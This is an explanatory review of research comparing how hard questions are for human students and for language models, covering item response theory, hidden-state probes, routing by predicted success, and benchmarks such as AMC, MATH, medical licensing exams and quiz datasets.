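A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% if the student's ability is two units higher and 12% if it is two units lower. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit a table of right and wrong answers, so a question that only strong students attempted doesn't look easy just because most of them got it right. Researchers can also treat language models as the students, which gives each question a difficulty for models.

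A single difficulty scale assumes that everyone finds the same questions hard. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) instead fitted five scales to answers from 155 quiz players and about 70 computer systems. People did better on questions with indirect clues, while large models such as GPT-4-Turbo did better on questions full of specific names and details.

### Competition mathematics

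Lugoloobi and colleagues compared difficulty for people and for models on about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Each problem has a difficulty score estimated from students' results using item response theory. To measure the models' success rates, the team sampled 50 answers per problem from two small Qwen models and five per problem from GPT-OSS-20B at each of three reasoning levels.

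They then trained linear probes on each model's hidden state before the answer, some to predict how hard humans find a problem and others to predict the model's own success rate. They used 640 problems for training, 160 for choosing settings and 2,975 for testing. The table gives rank correlations for the probes and, for comparison, for a predictor based only on the problem's words.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
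|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate, words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probes recover human difficulty much better than they recover the model's own success rate, and the success signal weakens as GPT-OSS reasons for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models represent human difficulty robustly, but represent their own chances of success in a less accessible form.

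Much of the information about human difficulty is in the text, though, since the words alone give a correlation of at least 0.72. Adding the hidden state raises that correlation by 0.09 to 0.15, and raises the correlation for the success rate by 0.15 to 0.19. These gains aren't strictly comparable, because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, but they don't suggest that hidden states are especially informative about what students find difficult.

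### Does longer reasoning hide the signal?

The success correlation could fall from 0.58 to 0.40 even if the hidden state were equally informative at every reasoning level. Sampling noise can't explain the fall, because it limits the correlation by about the same amount at all three levels. With five samples per problem, even a perfect predictor would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.91. Noise could explain why the correlation is lower for GPT-OSS at low reasoning than for the Qwen models, since dividing 0.58 by 0.91 gives 0.64, which matches the Qwen result.

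Ties are a better explanation. As reasoning gets longer, more problems have a perfect record of five correct answers out of five. A linear probe gives practically every problem a different score, so it can't reproduce those ties. In the extreme case, the model either always solves a problem or always fails it. If it fails on a share w of the problems, the highest possible rank correlation is

√(3w(1 − w))

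Lugoloobi and colleagues report how often a majority vote over five answers was wrong, which gives a rough value for w:

| Reasoning level | Majority vote wrong | Highest possible correlation | Measured correlation | Measured ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.7% | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 22.2% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| High | 16.3% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

On this estimate, ties explain most of the fall. It is rough because some success rates lie between 0 and 1, which breaks some of the ties. Exam designers face a related problem when they use models to simulate students. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), difficulty estimates become unreliable when nearly all the simulated students answer correctly.

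The comparison between 0.83 and 0.40 isn't fair, because the human scores come from many students and vary continuously, while the model's labels have only six levels. More of the gap is probably real for the Qwen models, which were sampled 50 times per problem. Sorting the human scores into six levels, with the same share of problems in each level as in the model's labels, would show how much of the gap remains.

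### Two failures on AIME

AUROC compares only pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so ties in the labels don't lower it. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether GPT-OSS's majority vote would be correct, and the average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high. That average covers three test sets of very different sizes:

| Test set | Problems | Low | Medium | High |
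|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| **Average** | | **0.78** | **0.70** | **0.64** |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

At high reasoning, GPT-OSS solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends on where the probe ranked two failures. With AIME excluded, the average AUROC falls only from 0.81 to 0.77 as reasoning increases, and the AUROC on MATH doesn't fall.

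The same two failures also explain why a small non-linear network seems to recover much of the signal lost at high reasoning, with an average AUROC of 0.76. Its whole advantage over the linear probe comes from AIME, and it did worse than the probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

The fall in AUROC on the AMC problems is better evidence because it is based on nearly 3,000 problems. But it may be due to having too few failures to learn from. If the 640 training problems were as hard as the rest, they would include about 250 failures at low reasoning but only about 100 at high reasoning. MATH has 6,000 training problems, including around 480 failures even at high reasoning, and its AUROC held steady. Training on the same number of failures at each reasoning level would test this explanation.

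### Human difficulty as a predictor of failure

Students' results predicted GPT-OSS's failures on AMC problems to some extent, but the success probe predicted them better at every reasoning level. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning to 0.45 at high reasoning. Students' results therefore become less predictive as the model solves more of the problems that students find hard, although noisier probe predictions may account for part of the fall in correlation.

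GPT-OSS also writes more on problems that students find hard, including many that it solves reliably. But its outputs also tended to be longer on problems it solved less often. The results therefore don't support Lugoloobi and colleagues' interpretation that the length of its reasoning reflects human difficulty rather than its own chance of failure.

### Routing by predicted success

Human difficulty is the same whichever model answers, so it can't show which model to use without a record of how each one performs at each level. Success probes can, because each model has its own. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that weighs predicted success against cost to choose among GPT-OSS at its three reasoning levels and two 7-billion-parameter models. These are the results on the 5,000 MATH problems, with five answers per problem:

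| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS at high reasoning for every problem | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probe router | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| GPT-OSS at medium reasoning for every problem | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Router that samples every model and checks agreement | 92.4% | $77.88 |
| Router with perfect knowledge | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matches the accuracy of high reasoning at 69% lower cost, which is the source of the study's headline figure of 70%. Using medium reasoning for every problem costs 71% less than high reasoning and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy, so most of the saving comes from avoiding high reasoning, which a company could do without a probe. Compared with medium reasoning, the router gains 0.7 points of accuracy and costs about 7% more.

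Results on the other benchmarks are mixed. On AIME 2025, the router matched the best model's 28 correct answers at about 35% lower cost. On GSM8K, it was no more accurate than Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone and cost slightly more.

### Exams and quizzes

Competition mathematics is a special case, because a wrong answer usually comes from faulty reasoning rather than a missing fact. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, cover a wider range of exams. They had 21 models answer questions whose difficulty for students was known, used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for the models, and compared the two difficulties.

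The agreement was weakest on the most fact-heavy exam, the US medical licensing examination, with a rank correlation of 0.13. Ties also lower this figure, since 76% of the questions were each solved by at least 90% of the models. But a simpler comparison also shows little relationship. Of the third of questions that medical students found hardest, 30% were ones that more than a tenth of the models got wrong, compared with about 22% of the remaining questions. For SAT mathematics, the shares are about 68% and 34%.

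A quiz question can be harder for a model, but barely harder for people, when its answer has no Wikipedia entry. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with users of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 questions. GPT-4o's error rate was 3.4% when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 12.7% when it had no entry at all, while the human error rate went from 58.1% to 59.5%. The human rates are high because players could buzz in before the question ended. Errors by people and models were still positively correlated overall.

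In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026), 30 open models answered French multiple-choice questions that quiz writers had sorted into three levels of difficulty. Average accuracy was 60% on the beginner level, 52% on the second and 48% on the third, so the writers' ratings somewhat predicted the models' accuracy. Accuracy also depended on topic. Every model correctly answered a question about the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly answered one about what was on a pin in *The Hunger Games*.

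Mosolova and Seddah also asked five people to answer questions on the six topics that models found hardest. People's scores declined gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed near chance at every level. The models' low scores are partly a result of the topic selection, since a topic with a very low average can't have a high score at any level.

Expert ratings and other stand-ins for human results are no better at predicting difficulty for models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to leaderboard results from thousands of models on six benchmarks. School grade, expert ratings and similar measures mostly correlated weakly with difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human-rated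 difficulty and model difficulty in mathematics.

By contrast, *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) found that AI models tended to have lower pass rates on the programming exam problems that fewer students passed, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The published p-values suggest that the study used only about eight problems, so the true correlation could be much lower.

### Easy for people, hard for models

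On each of Li and colleagues' four exams, most models failed on no more than 1.3% of the questions in the third that students found easiest. An exam question that students find easy therefore probably carries little risk of model failure, though many hard questions also carry little risk.

Models don't always fail on the queries that people find hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests 18 recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 prompts that are simple for people, with six answers to each. Models got 89% right on the original prompts that all four human raters had solved, and 93% on those that three of the four had solved. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did especially badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

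The team's choice of prompts exaggerates this mismatch. The writers designed the prompts to make models fail, and the team kept only those that at least three of the four raters had solved, which removed most of the variation in human difficulty. A reviewer also attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to slips by the raters. The benchmark shows that a strong model can fail on a prompt that people find easy, but not how often this happens with ordinary queries.

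### Using human results to label queries

The data in *The Shared Word* (Van Noord and Voors, 2026) can show what happens when human results replace sampled labels. Van Noord and Voors collected three human answers to each of 200 Dutch word puzzles, in which three clues point to one word. Each model answered every puzzle six times, once for each order of the clues.

| Puzzles, by number of correct human answers | Number of puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong | Gemma 3 27B, wrong |
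|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 27.5% | 78.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 9.6% | 66.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 6.6% | 58.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 4.7% | 44.2% |

Suppose a team labels as risky the 43 puzzles that no person solved. Those puzzles account for just over half of the wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, so the label is informative. But Sol answers them correctly 72.5% of the time, so the label is usually wrong as a prediction of failure.

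Human results are more useful for deciding where to sample. Sol's error rate is 27.5% on the puzzles nobody solved and about 7% on the rest, so the team will find more failures by taking extra samples on the first group. The team should still sample some of the easy queries, especially those that involve counting or images, because human results don't help predict failures there.

Good human data is also hard to collect. Each medical licensing question in Li and colleagues' study had answers from more than 300 students, whereas a sampled label may need only six or ten answers from a model. If a dataset already has reference answers, sampling is usually the easier way to measure risk. Asking a model to guess how hard students would find a question doesn't help much. In the same study, such guesses had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results and predicted the model's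 own errors with an AUROC of 0.56.

A team also can't set a risk threshold from human success rates alone, because models have different error rates on puzzles that people find equally hard. On puzzles that all three people solved, Gemma is wrong 44% of the time and Sol about 5%. The team would need sampled answers from each model to convert human difficulty into a hallucination rate.
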